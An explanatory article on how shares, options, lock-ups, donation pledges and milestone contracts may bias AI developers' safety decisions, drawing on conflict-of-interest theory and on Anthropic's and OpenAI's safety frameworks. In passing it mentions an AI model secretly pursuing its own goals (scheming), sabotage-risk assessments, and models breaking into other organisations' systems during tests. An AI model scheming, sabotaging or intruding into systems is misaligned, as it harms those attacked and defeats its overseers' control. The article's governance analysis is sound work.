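# Financial incentives and bias in AI developers' safety decisions

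## What is a conflict of interest in an AI safety decision?

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, could unduly influence a judgement that someone has a duty to make on other grounds. Here, that judgement is a safety decision, which is a choice about testing, training, releasing, restricting, pausing or reporting on an artificial intelligence (AI) model because of the harm it might do. Companies that build advanced AI models decide largely for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train further or to release. The people who make these decisions often own shares in the company, and the company may have signed contracts under which payments are made only when a model reaches the market or a certain level of ability.

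In a hypothetical case, a safety lead at an AI developer has a week to judge whether a new model would significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the company's rules, a model with that ability cannot go on sale until stronger safeguards are ready, which will take another three months. In the test, volunteers who used the model did somewhat better than those who did not, but the groups were small and two of the graders disagreed. The lead owns 10,000 shares in the company. Nobody has asked her to lie, and a careful person could defend either answer.

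Real jobs come close to this. In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the job involves running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needs further safeguards or restrictions, and it pays a base salary of $550,000 plus equity in the company.

### Two definitions

Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long had financial ties to the companies whose products they judge. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the basic distinction between primary and secondary interests in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). The US Institute of Medicine drew on his work in 2009. Its definition, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, describes a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a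 risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest.

The safety lead's primary interest is a correct answer about the danger. Her secondary interests include the value of her shares, promotion, and the good opinion of colleagues who have worked for a year on the launch. None of these is improper unless it carries too much weight in the decision, and the National Academies concede that there is no numerical threshold for too much. Conflict-of-interest policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, though these may corrupt a decision just as much. Under this definition, the lead has a conflict of interest even if her secondary interests never sway her, so saying that she has one describes her situation without judging her character.

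In the encyclopedia entry *Conflict of Interest*, the philosopher Michael Davis says a person has a conflict of interest when someone else justifiably relies on that person's judgement and the person has an interest that tends to interfere with using that judgement properly. Davis defines judgement as the ability to get certain decisions right more often than a clerk would with the same information and a book of rules. Adding up a model's score on a multiple-choice test does not require judgement, because if two people reach different totals, one has made a mistake that a check will find. Deciding whether a small gap between two groups of volunteers amounts to "significant help" does require it, because two able people may disagree without either being plainly wrong, and an observer can rarely tell from a single decision whose judgement is better. An interest is any influence that makes judgement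 less reliable than it would normally be, short of making the person incompetent. Money and family are the usual examples, but Davis also counts gratitude and a person's own earlier statements.

The two accounts identify mostly the same cases, but Davis's more clearly implies that disclosing an interest does not solve the problem. A lead who announces her shareholding has deceived nobody, yet her reading of the test is still less reliable than it would be without the shares.

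Davis's account is also harder to apply to AI safety than to medicine. A doctor judges on behalf of a patient, whereas a safety lead clearly judges on behalf of her employer and has no contract with the public, which would bear much of the harm. But Davis treats proper judgement as a social fact that depends partly on what people invite others to expect. A company that publishes rules for handling catastrophic risk has arguably invited the public to expect proper judgement about that risk.

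Some lawyers think the modern definitions are too loose. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), defends an older legal definition, under which a person has a conflict when they have an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and also have incentives or divided loyalties that encourage them to breach it. He worries that if "secondary interests" include every intellectual commitment, any source of bias will count as a conflict, and efforts to control financial conflicts will weaken. In Rodwin's view, a safety lead who has always thought fears about AI overblown is biased by an opinion, which should be treated differently from a conflict of interest. Shares and contracts count as conflicts under all three definitions.

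### Incentive, bias and misconduct

A person has an incentive when one outcome would leave them better off than another. If news of a delay would push down the share price, the safety lead has an incentive to find the model below the threshold, whether or not she acts on it. She may also have an incentive in the other direction, since a disaster after release could leave her far worse off than a delay would.

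Bias is a systematic lean in judgements, and it may be unconscious. Suppose the lead rules on ten borderline results over two years and puts all ten below the threshold, while equally skilled colleagues who own no shares study the same data and put four above it. Each of her rulings may be defensible on its own. The lean shows up only across all ten, and even then another difference between her and her colleagues might explain it. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* describes how, in laboratory research, a scientist with a large financial interest may unwittingly skew how patients are enrolled, which statistical methods are chosen or even how objective measurements are read.

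Misconduct is a knowing breach of a duty or rule. The lead commits misconduct if she deletes the results of the volunteers who did best with the model, or if she tells the board that a test took place when it did not.

People often confuse having a financial interest with being biased or committing misconduct, so a question about shares sounds like an accusation of fraud. The *RCR Casebook* from the Office of Research Integrity, the US agency that oversees research misconduct, distinguishes them by noting that researchers may let legitimate interests take precedence over their duties "knowingly or unknowingly". The Online Ethics Center argues that unintentional bias can be the more serious threat because the biased person is unaware of it, but this doesn't show how often bias occurs. There is a separate dispute about whether an interest's tendency to distort judgment should count against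 a decision when nobody has shown misconduct.

### Safety frameworks and the people who apply them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards apply at each level of capability. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. The invented case follows the rule for High.

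Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a looser arrangement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, names four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one for the automation of research. For each threshold, the policy gives the company's own plan and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Crossing a threshold therefore calls for stronger protections but does not automatically stop a release. Anthropic explains its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that a report can describe industry-wide risk as unacceptably high even while Anthropic proceeds.

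The thresholds leave a good deal to judgement in Davis's sense. A model meets the one for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and finds it "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. An earlier version of the policy had a related threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but admitted that reaching that conclusion took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The admission is not evidence of bias, but bias could affect assessments this subjective.

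The table shows who makes each kind of safety decision under Anthropic's current policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees that helps choose the company's board.

| Safety decision | Who takes it | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run | Internal experts, who conduct the risk assessment | The policy gives no highly specific list of tests that would settle a threshold |
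| How to read an ambiguous result | The experts draft and colleagues comment; the chief executive and the officer rule on whether the assessment is adequate | How much weight to give to weak or conflicting evidence |
| Whether a model crosses a threshold | The same people, through the Risk Report; the officer interprets the policy's terms | Words such as "significantly" and "plausible" |
| Release | The chief executive and the officer; the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report if the case rests heavily on the risks that other developers already pose | Whether benefits justify the remaining risk |
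| Pause | The chief executive and the officer, as part of their ruling on development plans | Outside certain scenarios involving competitors, the company promises only to "strongly consider" one |
| Disclosure of a safety incident | For a breach of the policy, the company must tell the board if the report is substantiated and the safety risk material; it may tell the public | What counts as material, and whether to publish |

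The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic's log lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so a threshold could realistically change, and the decision to change one is also exposed to conflicts of interest.

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

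At both companies, then, executives ordinarily make the final decision. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that, before that point, leading developers also largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Outsiders can even struggle to learn which evidence a decision rested on. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They could not establish whether the argument had played any part in the decision to deploy the model.

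Anthropic's policy requires the outsiders who formally review a Risk Report to be disinterested, meaning that they have no personal financial stake in how a decision comes out. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting line must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The policy's list of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties contains no matching condition. This difference has a practical reason, because a company can choose reviewers from outside but must find its executives within. Still, a shareholding disqualifies someone who only comments on the risk, but not the people who decide whether to accept it.

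### Shares, options and contracts

A share is a slice of ownership in a company, and its value rises and falls with the company's prospects. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Options magnify changes in the share price. Suppose the share price falls from $100 to $90 on news of a delay. If the safety lead holds 10,000 shares, they lose a tenth of their value, or $100,000. If she instead holds 10,000 options to buy at $80, her potential gain halves, from $200,000 to $100,000.

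Vesting is the schedule on which an employee comes to own shares that the company promised as pay. A typical schedule runs for several years, and an employee who leaves early gives up any unvested shares, so resigning over a safety decision can be expensive. A lock-up is a period after a stock market listing during which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares. Under both arrangements, how much a person gains from her shares can depend on particular dates. A three-month delay may not affect the money the lead can spend this year, but it may still cost her a great deal if it falls just before her lock-up ends.

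The remaining terms concern the company's own money. Investors often pay in instalments, called tranches, and may hold back a later one until the company meets a condition. A milestone trigger is an event, such as a product launch or a stock market listing, that makes a payment due or brings a right into effect under a contract. A purchase commitment is a contractual duty to pay for computing capacity, often whether or not the company uses it. If a developer has committed to $12 billion of computing a year and delays a new model for a quarter while it waits for safeguards, it still owes $3 billion for that quarter.

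### Personal stakes and the company's stakes

The company's financial stakes affect the safety lead indirectly, through the share price if she owns shares, and through budgets, bonuses and job security if she does not. The $3 billion is not her own money, and her salary does not fall if a tranche fails to arrive. Personal and company stakes can also diverge. An executive who has sold every share no longer gains from a higher price but still answers for the company's debts, while a junior tester with a large grant of shares may know nothing of the contracts.

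They also differ morally. The lead has no duty to protect her own shareholding, so it is a secondary interest under any definition. Executives do have a duty to look after the company's finances. When they weigh a missed payment to creditors against a dangerous capability, they may face what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, in which two duties require different actions and neither automatically takes priority. The standard medical example is a doctor who must either keep a contagious patient's secret or warn the person at risk. A developer that has publicly promised to put safety first has a weaker case that neither duty takes priority, though it still owes its creditors the money.

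A conflict of obligation can become a conflict of interest. E. Haavi Morreim, in another entry titled *Conflict of Interest*, describes hospital staff whose duty to follow the institution's orders may clash with their view of what is best for a patient. Their own interests become involved when siding with the patient could harm them personally. In one case, a nurse who believed that dialysing a patient was pointless and inhumane lost her job for refusing to do it. A safety lead who owns no shares can be in the same position if her job depends on people who have promised investors a release.

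## What do shares and options reward at AI companies?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings for the sale describe in unusual detail what people at an AI developer own and when they may sell it. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on outstanding shares, or about $1.5 trillion including options and other promised shares, according to The Tech Portal.

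Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports estimates from Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares, that about 5,100 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold stock worth more than $1 million, about 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million. The figures for the seven founders are firmer. Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026), which draws on the prospectus (the document that describes a company to potential investors), reports that each founder owns between 232 and 245 million shares. At the offer price, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion.

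### When Anthropic's shareholders can sell

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, and the founders wait longest. The table takes the employee terms from Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* and the founders' terms from Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The founders' terms come from a version of the prospectus that predates the final price.

| Holder | Early sales | Later sales |
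|---|---|---|
| Employees other than founders | Up to 10% of their shares on the first trading day, 19 November 2026; another 35% after the first quarterly results, due early in 2027 | Mostly under trading plans that they must arrange in advance |
| Founders | Some shares in the offering itself; up to 29% of the locked-up shares from about mid-May 2027 at the latest | The rest from about mid-November 2027 at the latest |

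The trading plans are called 10b5-1 plans, after the American securities rule behind them. An employee commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale. The plan can be set up only during a five-day window around the company's quarterly results. The law then requires a wait of at least 30 days before a sale, which Anthropic is extending to 60 for many of its staff. Companies usually impose such plans only on senior managers. According to Mint, imposing them on everyone reduces the risk of insider trading and lets executives talk more openly with staff about sensitive matters.

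Prearranged share sales also affect safety decisions. An employee who learns in March that a model has failed a test for dangerous capabilities cannot rush to sell before the public finds out. But if she already has a sale scheduled for 20 April, an announcement before then could cost her a great deal, while a later one would not affect the sale. She therefore has a financial reason to want the result hidden for the few weeks until the sale, but not permanently.

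Before the listing, staff relied on share sales that the company arranged. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic offered in May 2025 to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million per person. Anthropic was then valued at $61.5 billion. Those who kept their shares have since made very large gains, and many now have far more wealth in one company than a financial adviser would recommend.

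### What vesting rewards

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, joined in 2024 with options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A quarter of them vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. At the $83 offer price, each month he stays until the grant fully vests brings him about $24 million. A Reuters report on an earlier draft of the filing, carried in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*, put the grant at 1.4 million options, but his exercised and unexercised options at the end of 2025 total exactly 14 million.

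Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei, also receive restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once conditions are met. Each received 1,717,000 units in June 2025 and about 2.9 million more during 2026. To collect the shares, they had to keep working for Anthropic, and the registration for its stock market listing had to take effect. Until November 2026, a safety decision that delayed the listing would also have delayed these awards.

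The trigger probably mattered little to the Amodeis. All the units together are worth about $384 million at the offer price, or roughly 2% of what each of them already owned. The trigger mattered more to Rao, who had no founder's stake and received 1,862,140 units in February 2026, worth about $155 million at the same price.

According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, Anthropic says it pays its executives mostly in equity to retain them and to align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. None of the reported conditions on that equity concerns safety, so an executive who signs off an overconfident risk assessment receives the same number of shares as one who signs off a sound one. The company can take back pay after a financial restatement (a correction to its published accounts), but an error about a model's capabilities would not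 by itself lead to a restatement.

Some terms make it easier to disagree. Under agreements signed in October 2026, the Amodeis and Rao each receive an extra 12 months of vesting on their time-based awards if the company dismisses them without cause or they resign for what the contract counts as good reason. An executive who lost her job after insisting on a delay would therefore lose less than she otherwise might. The agreements cover three people, all senior enough to have other ways to raise objections.

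OpenAI used to make new employees wait a year before any of their equity vested. It cut the wait to six months in April 2025, and The Wall Street Journal reported that December that it had abolished the wait so that recruits could take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any shares. New employees now have slightly less to lose by objecting to a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received no shares when the company restructured in October 2025, which is unusual for the head of a large technology company.

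### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI employees could lose equity even after it had vested, when employees generally assume it is theirs. They held profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of the company's profits. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that anyone who refused to sign or later broke the promise could lose their vested units. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

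Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, and later said that the equity he expected to lose as a result made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested units. OpenAI said it had never used this power and never would. It removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except those to whom the company had made the same promise in return.

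Nobody is known to have lost vested equity in this way, but the threat still matters to anyone studying how OpenAI made its safety decisions before 2024. Former employees are among the few people who could describe those decisions from the inside, and many of them risked losing a large sum of money if they criticized the company, so the lack of criticism from most of them is only weak evidence that they were satisfied.

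### Awards that name the product

Ordinary shares reward a higher share price, however the company achieves it, but Elon Musk's pay at Tesla also depends on specific operational targets. Under an award that shareholders approved in November 2025, Musk can earn up to about 424 million shares in twelve instalments. For each instalment, Tesla must reach a set market value, rising from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, and meet one operational target. Some of these targets are for profits and car deliveries, but three concern AI products: ten million active subscriptions to Tesla's self-driving software, one million robotaxis in commercial service, and one million AI-powered robots delivered.

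If Tesla spent another six months testing a new version of its driving software before release, the wait could delay one of Musk's share instalments as well as the company's revenue. The targets are based on vehicles in service, not accidents avoided. But safety affects them indirectly, since a regulator could ground the fleet after a bad crash. The shares Musk earns take at least seven and a half years from the award date to vest, so a failure that ruined Tesla before then would also ruin the award.

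Musk's award at SpaceX, which now also develops the Grok AI models, has a weaker connection to AI. According to The Straits Times, he will receive restricted shares with extra votes if the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts one million people on Mars. Better versions of Grok might help raise the valuation, but releasing one a few months early seems unlikely to determine whether SpaceX meets the Mars condition.

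### What a delay could cost an employee

In a hypothetical case, an Anthropic employee owns 100,000 shares when the company lists. After the first quarterly results she may sell 35% of them, or 35,000 shares, which would bring in $2,905,000 at $83 a share. Shortly before the results, the company announces that it is holding back its next model for safety reasons, and the share price falls by 20% to $66.40. Her 35,000 shares would now bring in $2,324,000, so the delay has cost her $581,000.

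The 20% is an assumption, and a real delay might move the price much less. Anthropic's shares can also swing widely without a delay. On their first day of trading, they opened at $111.50 and closed 13% lower at $97.17. They fell further the next morning, which Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* attributed to investors' worries that employees would sell. Other AI stocks were also falling that day.

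The loss may also be temporary. If the model comes out three months later and the price recovers, the employee can arrange a trading plan and sell then. She loses the $581,000 permanently only if the price stays down or she needs the money right away. An employee who has agreed to buy a house in San Francisco that spring could therefore feel much more pressure than a colleague with identical holdings and no plans for the money.

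Her influence over the decision also matters. Suppose she is a junior tester whose report has a one in a hundred chance of causing the delay. Her expected loss from writing it is $5,810, which is small beside her other reasons for doing the job well. A founder who can order the delay himself would lose about $4 billion of a $20 billion holding, though he could not have sold most of it that winter anyway. The conflict of interest is concentrated at the top of the company because both money and influence are concentrated there.

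For options, these sums also depend on when the holder received them. At the $1.30 exercise price of Rao's first grant, a fall in the share price from $83 to $66.40 cuts the gain by 20%, almost the same as for a share. At the $17.66 exercise price of the options that Anthropic's executives received in February 2026, it cuts the gain by 25%. Someone who received options at $83 would gain nothing by exercising them until the price rose above $83 again. Recent recruits with options may therefore be more sensitive to a delay, in proportion to what they hold, than people who joined early.

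### How a dangerous release can pay

Now suppose that the same employee still has all 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, and that the company is considering a release. There is a 99% chance that the release goes well and lifts the share price by 5%. There is a 1% chance that it causes a disaster that leaves the shares worthless. For each dollar of stock, the expected value after the release is:

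0.99 × $1.05 + 0.01 × $0 = $1.0395

On average, then, she gains almost 4%, or about $328,000. If she cared only about the average value of her shares, she would favour the release as long as the chance of disaster was below about 4.8%, where the average gain falls to zero.

The calculation leaves out the effects on everyone else. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts or the damages it owes. Suppose the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm to people outside the company. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $100 billion, while Anthropic's shareholders, who hold $1.1 trillion of stock, would have an expected gain of about $43 billion. The release would therefore be an expected net loss for the world unless it brought outsiders benefits worth more than the $57 billion difference.

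Lawsuits only partly close this gap. The prospect of paying damages would make shareholders more careful about accidents the company could afford. But once damages exceed everything the company has, further harm costs its shareholders nothing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. It is most serious for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, because these harms are the most likely to exceed what even a trillion-dollar company could pay.

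A newly granted option makes the gamble even more attractive. Its holder benefits from any rise in the share price, but if the company collapses she loses only the chance of future gains, because she has not yet paid for the shares.

### The case that shareholders are careful

Many people would reject the bet above even if they thought only of themselves. Losing $8.3 million would change the employee's life far more than gaining $415,000, the amount she makes if the release goes well. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth as much to her as the one before. On that assumption, if the employee has $500,000 in other savings, she should refuse the release once the chance of disaster passes about 1.6%, instead of 4.8%. She would still accept the 1% risk in the example.

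Anthropic's rules also keep its executives exposed to changes in the share price. Executives may not hedge, which means buying financial protection against a fall in the price, or pledge their shares as security for a loan.

Shareholders can also lose a great deal from failures much smaller than a catastrophe. Vedomosti notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists its dispute with the Pentagon as a risk to investors, along with the cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. A company will lose customers if its products attack them. An employee with a lot of stock therefore has a good financial reason to ask for another month of testing to prevent this kind of harm, and her shares may make her more careful about it than a salary would.

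Long holding periods make short-term changes in the share price matter less. A founder who cannot sell most of his shares until late 2027 gains little from a release that raises the price for a week but embarrasses the company months later. He also loses little if delaying a release lowers the price temporarily. In this respect, the founders' lock-up seems better suited to safety than the employees' terms, which let staff sell up to 45% of their shares by early 2027.

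Shares encourage caution only about harm that could lower the company's value, and only while the holder still owns them. Suppose a model gives an amateur crucial help with a biological weapon, and the attack comes two years later. Investigators may never find out which company's model the attacker used. Even if they do, the employee who judged the model safe could have sold all their shares by then, since a one-year lock-up is shorter than that delay. Many of the gravest risks in safety frameworks could involve harm that is similarly delayed and hard to trace. Equity therefore seems to give staff a reason to prevent failures that are quick and easy to trace, but much less reason to worry about others.

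### Giving the shares away

Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven of Anthropic's founders had promised to donate 80% of their wealth. At the time, Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion. They repeated the pledge in the prospectus, this time as 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the IPO offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

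The pledge greatly reduces what a founder personally stands to lose from a safety decision. If a delay cuts the value of a $20 billion holding by 20%, the founder loses $800 million and the charities lose $3.2 billion. The founder would still have $3.2 billion, so his way of life would be very unlikely to change. The pledge is therefore a serious reason to doubt that the founders would cut corners on safety to pay for personal luxuries.

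The charities' $3.2 billion creates a different incentive, because a person with several billion dollars gains little from another million, while a charity that distributes malaria nets can keep saving lives with each million it receives. A founder who sincerely cares about saving those lives has a strong reason to want a high share price, and he may find it easier to act on that reason because it is not selfish. Peter Singer, a moral philosopher who has influenced many donors in the technology industry, told the Associated Press that the new wealth was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to make an impact on extreme poverty. Someone who agrees with him could come to see a costly delay as a harm to the world's poorest people. Even if that were true in a particular case, it would distract the founder from judging whether the model is safe.

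Anthropic's donation scheme for employees can make this pull stronger. According to Mint, staff hired before 17 May 2024 may pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for every one they give. Those hired later may pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. Suppose an early employee has 100,000 vested shares and pledges 50,000. With the match, her chosen charities are due 200,000 shares, and she keeps 50,000. If the share price then fell 20% from $83, she would lose $830,000 instead of the $1.66 million she would have lost without the pledge, but her charities would lose $3.32 million. If she values the charities' money as much as her own, the pledge makes her stake in the share price two and a half times as large.

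Pledging to charity also gives employees some influence over the company. According to the blog thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, employees receive a class of shares almost entirely in proportion to their pledges. These shares carry votes on certain matters but no claim on profits.

Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna went further than a pledge. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally, KSL reports. They no longer stand to gain privately, but the nonprofit would still have more money to use if Anthropic's shares rose.

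The charities would depend less on Anthropic's share price if they received the shares and sold them quickly, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, the company's decisions to release or hold back models will affect the value of the shares employees can give.

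## Which investments and contracts depend on capability or deployment?

A contract can tie billions of dollars to a single event, while a share price reflects everything investors know about a company. Since 2019, AI developers have signed contracts in which payments or rights depend on a stock market listing, a revenue target, the amount of computing capacity installed, or a finding that the developer has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across most kinds of work.

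If a developer is paid when its model reaches a certain ability, it has a reason to judge that ability generously. If the payment depends on revenue, it has a reason to release the model sooner, whatever the model can do. A contract that pays for installing chips has a weaker connection to safety decisions, because a company can install chips while holding a model back.

The table lists the main contracts and their status in November 2026.

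| Contract | What releases the money or right | Who decides whether it has happened | Likely pull on safety decisions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's last $35 billion for OpenAI | A stock market listing or an undisclosed milestone | OpenAI notifies Amazon; a court could settle a dispute | Towards an earlier listing; unknown for the milestone | Amazon had paid in full by 31 July 2026 |
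| Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI clause | A finding of AGI | OpenAI, joined by an expert panel from October 2025 | OpenAI towards the finding, Microsoft against it | Ended on 27 April 2026 |
| Google's $30 billion for Anthropic | Undisclosed revenue targets | Anthropic's accounts | Towards earlier release | In the contracts filed in October 2026 |
| Amazon's $15 billion of financing for Anthropic | Undisclosed amounts of computing capacity | A count of capacity | Slight | In the contracts filed in October 2026 |
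| AMD's shares for OpenAI | Chips deployed and AMD's share price | A count of capacity and the stock market | Slight | First instalment planned for the second half of 2026 |

### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter between the two companies that Amazon filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets the terms for the other $35 billion. Amazon could buy some or all of the remaining shares at any time before OpenAI listed on a stock market. Two events would oblige it to buy all of them.

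The first was a listing. Amazon had to pay four weeks after OpenAI gave notice that it planned to list, or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its registration statement, whichever was later. The second was a "Mandatory Funding Event". Amazon had to pay within five business days of hearing from OpenAI that the event had occurred. Amazon blacked out the definition in the public copy, saying the omitted terms were confidential and "not material". The terms are material to anyone asking whether OpenAI had a financial reason to overstate what its models could do, though they may not be to someone deciding whether to buy Amazon's shares.

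OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, so OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it had happened. That judgment was not necessarily final, because the undisclosed definition may name another judge, and either company could have taken a dispute to court in Delaware. A "Specified Event", whose definition is also undisclosed, could delay the payment for as long as it lasted. If the term covered something like a serious accident, OpenAI would also have had a reason to prevent accidents, or to be slow to recognise one.

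Many news reports have described the hidden milestone as AGI. The claim goes back to The Information, which cited three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives while the terms were under negotiation. *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times from about the start of April, later stated the condition as fact without citing a source. GeekWire took the opposite view because Altman had told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His remark doesn't settle the matter, because a deal that pays out when OpenAI reaches AGI doesn't stop there. The milestone may well have been AGI, but the public filing neither confirms it nor rules it out.

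The letter also fixed the price, which works out at about $688 a share. If OpenAI's shares had risen to $1,000, Amazon would have wanted to buy at $688 without any trigger. If they had fallen to $400, the remaining shares would have been worth about $20 billion, and Amazon would have preferred to keep its $35 billion. OpenAI could then have got the money only through one of the two mandatory events. Its incentive to conclude that the milestone had been reached would therefore have been greatest when its business was doing badly.

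Amazon paid early. *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (钛媒体), a Chinese report on Amazon's quarterly filing of 31 July 2026, says Amazon invested $13.7 billion of the remainder in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after the quarter ended. A mandatory event would normally have required Amazon to buy everything left at once, so the two payments look voluntary. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed for a listing on 8 June, but that filing was confidential, and the trigger also required a public filing.

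聯合新聞網's *亞馬遜500億美元投資OpenAI全數到位 取得約5%持股*, a Taiwanese article relaying Financial Times reporting, confirms that OpenAI had not met the conditions. People familiar with the deal said Amazon agreed to pay in full after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon's cloud business to serve OpenAI more freely. Between February and July 2026, up to $35 billion for OpenAI may therefore have depended on a capability finding, but no money under this letter does now.

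### The AGI clause

Under a now-defunct clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them.

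At first, the only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two competent people could easily disagree about whether a system met that description. A 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit instead. The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition was more precise, but deciding whether systems could generate those profits still required a forecast, and the figure measured commercial success more than intelligence.

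In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

Under these terms, the two companies had opposite financial interests in a finding of AGI, so their engineers could have had financial reasons to interpret the same test results differently. Suppose OpenAI still expected to pay Microsoft $10 billion as a share of its revenue, and a verified finding of AGI would have cancelled the payments. OpenAI would have been $10 billion better off, and Microsoft would have lost that amount in payments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Files for IPO Just Days After Anthropic* (2026) reports that Microsoft owned about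 27% of OpenAI, so its shares would have gained about $2.7 billion, leaving it about $7.3 billion worse off. Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive access to the technology.

The expert panel was a sensible response to this, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI too early and the panel could reject a premature declaration. However, the panel could not act until OpenAI made a declaration, so it offered no protection against a developer building a highly capable system and not admitting it. That error is usually more worrying for safety than a premature declaration.

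The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to rate its models' capabilities high, because a finding of AGI would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. Its safety framework created the opposite incentive, because finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold could delay the model's release. OpenAI would have struggled to tell Microsoft that a system outperformed people at most valuable work while telling the public that it could not help much with, say, a cyberattack. The clause may therefore have partly offset the usual incentive to understate dangerous capabilities, although only for a system that was already close to AGI. It ended before OpenAI made any declaration, so nobody can check whether either company would have let its financial interests distort its judgement.

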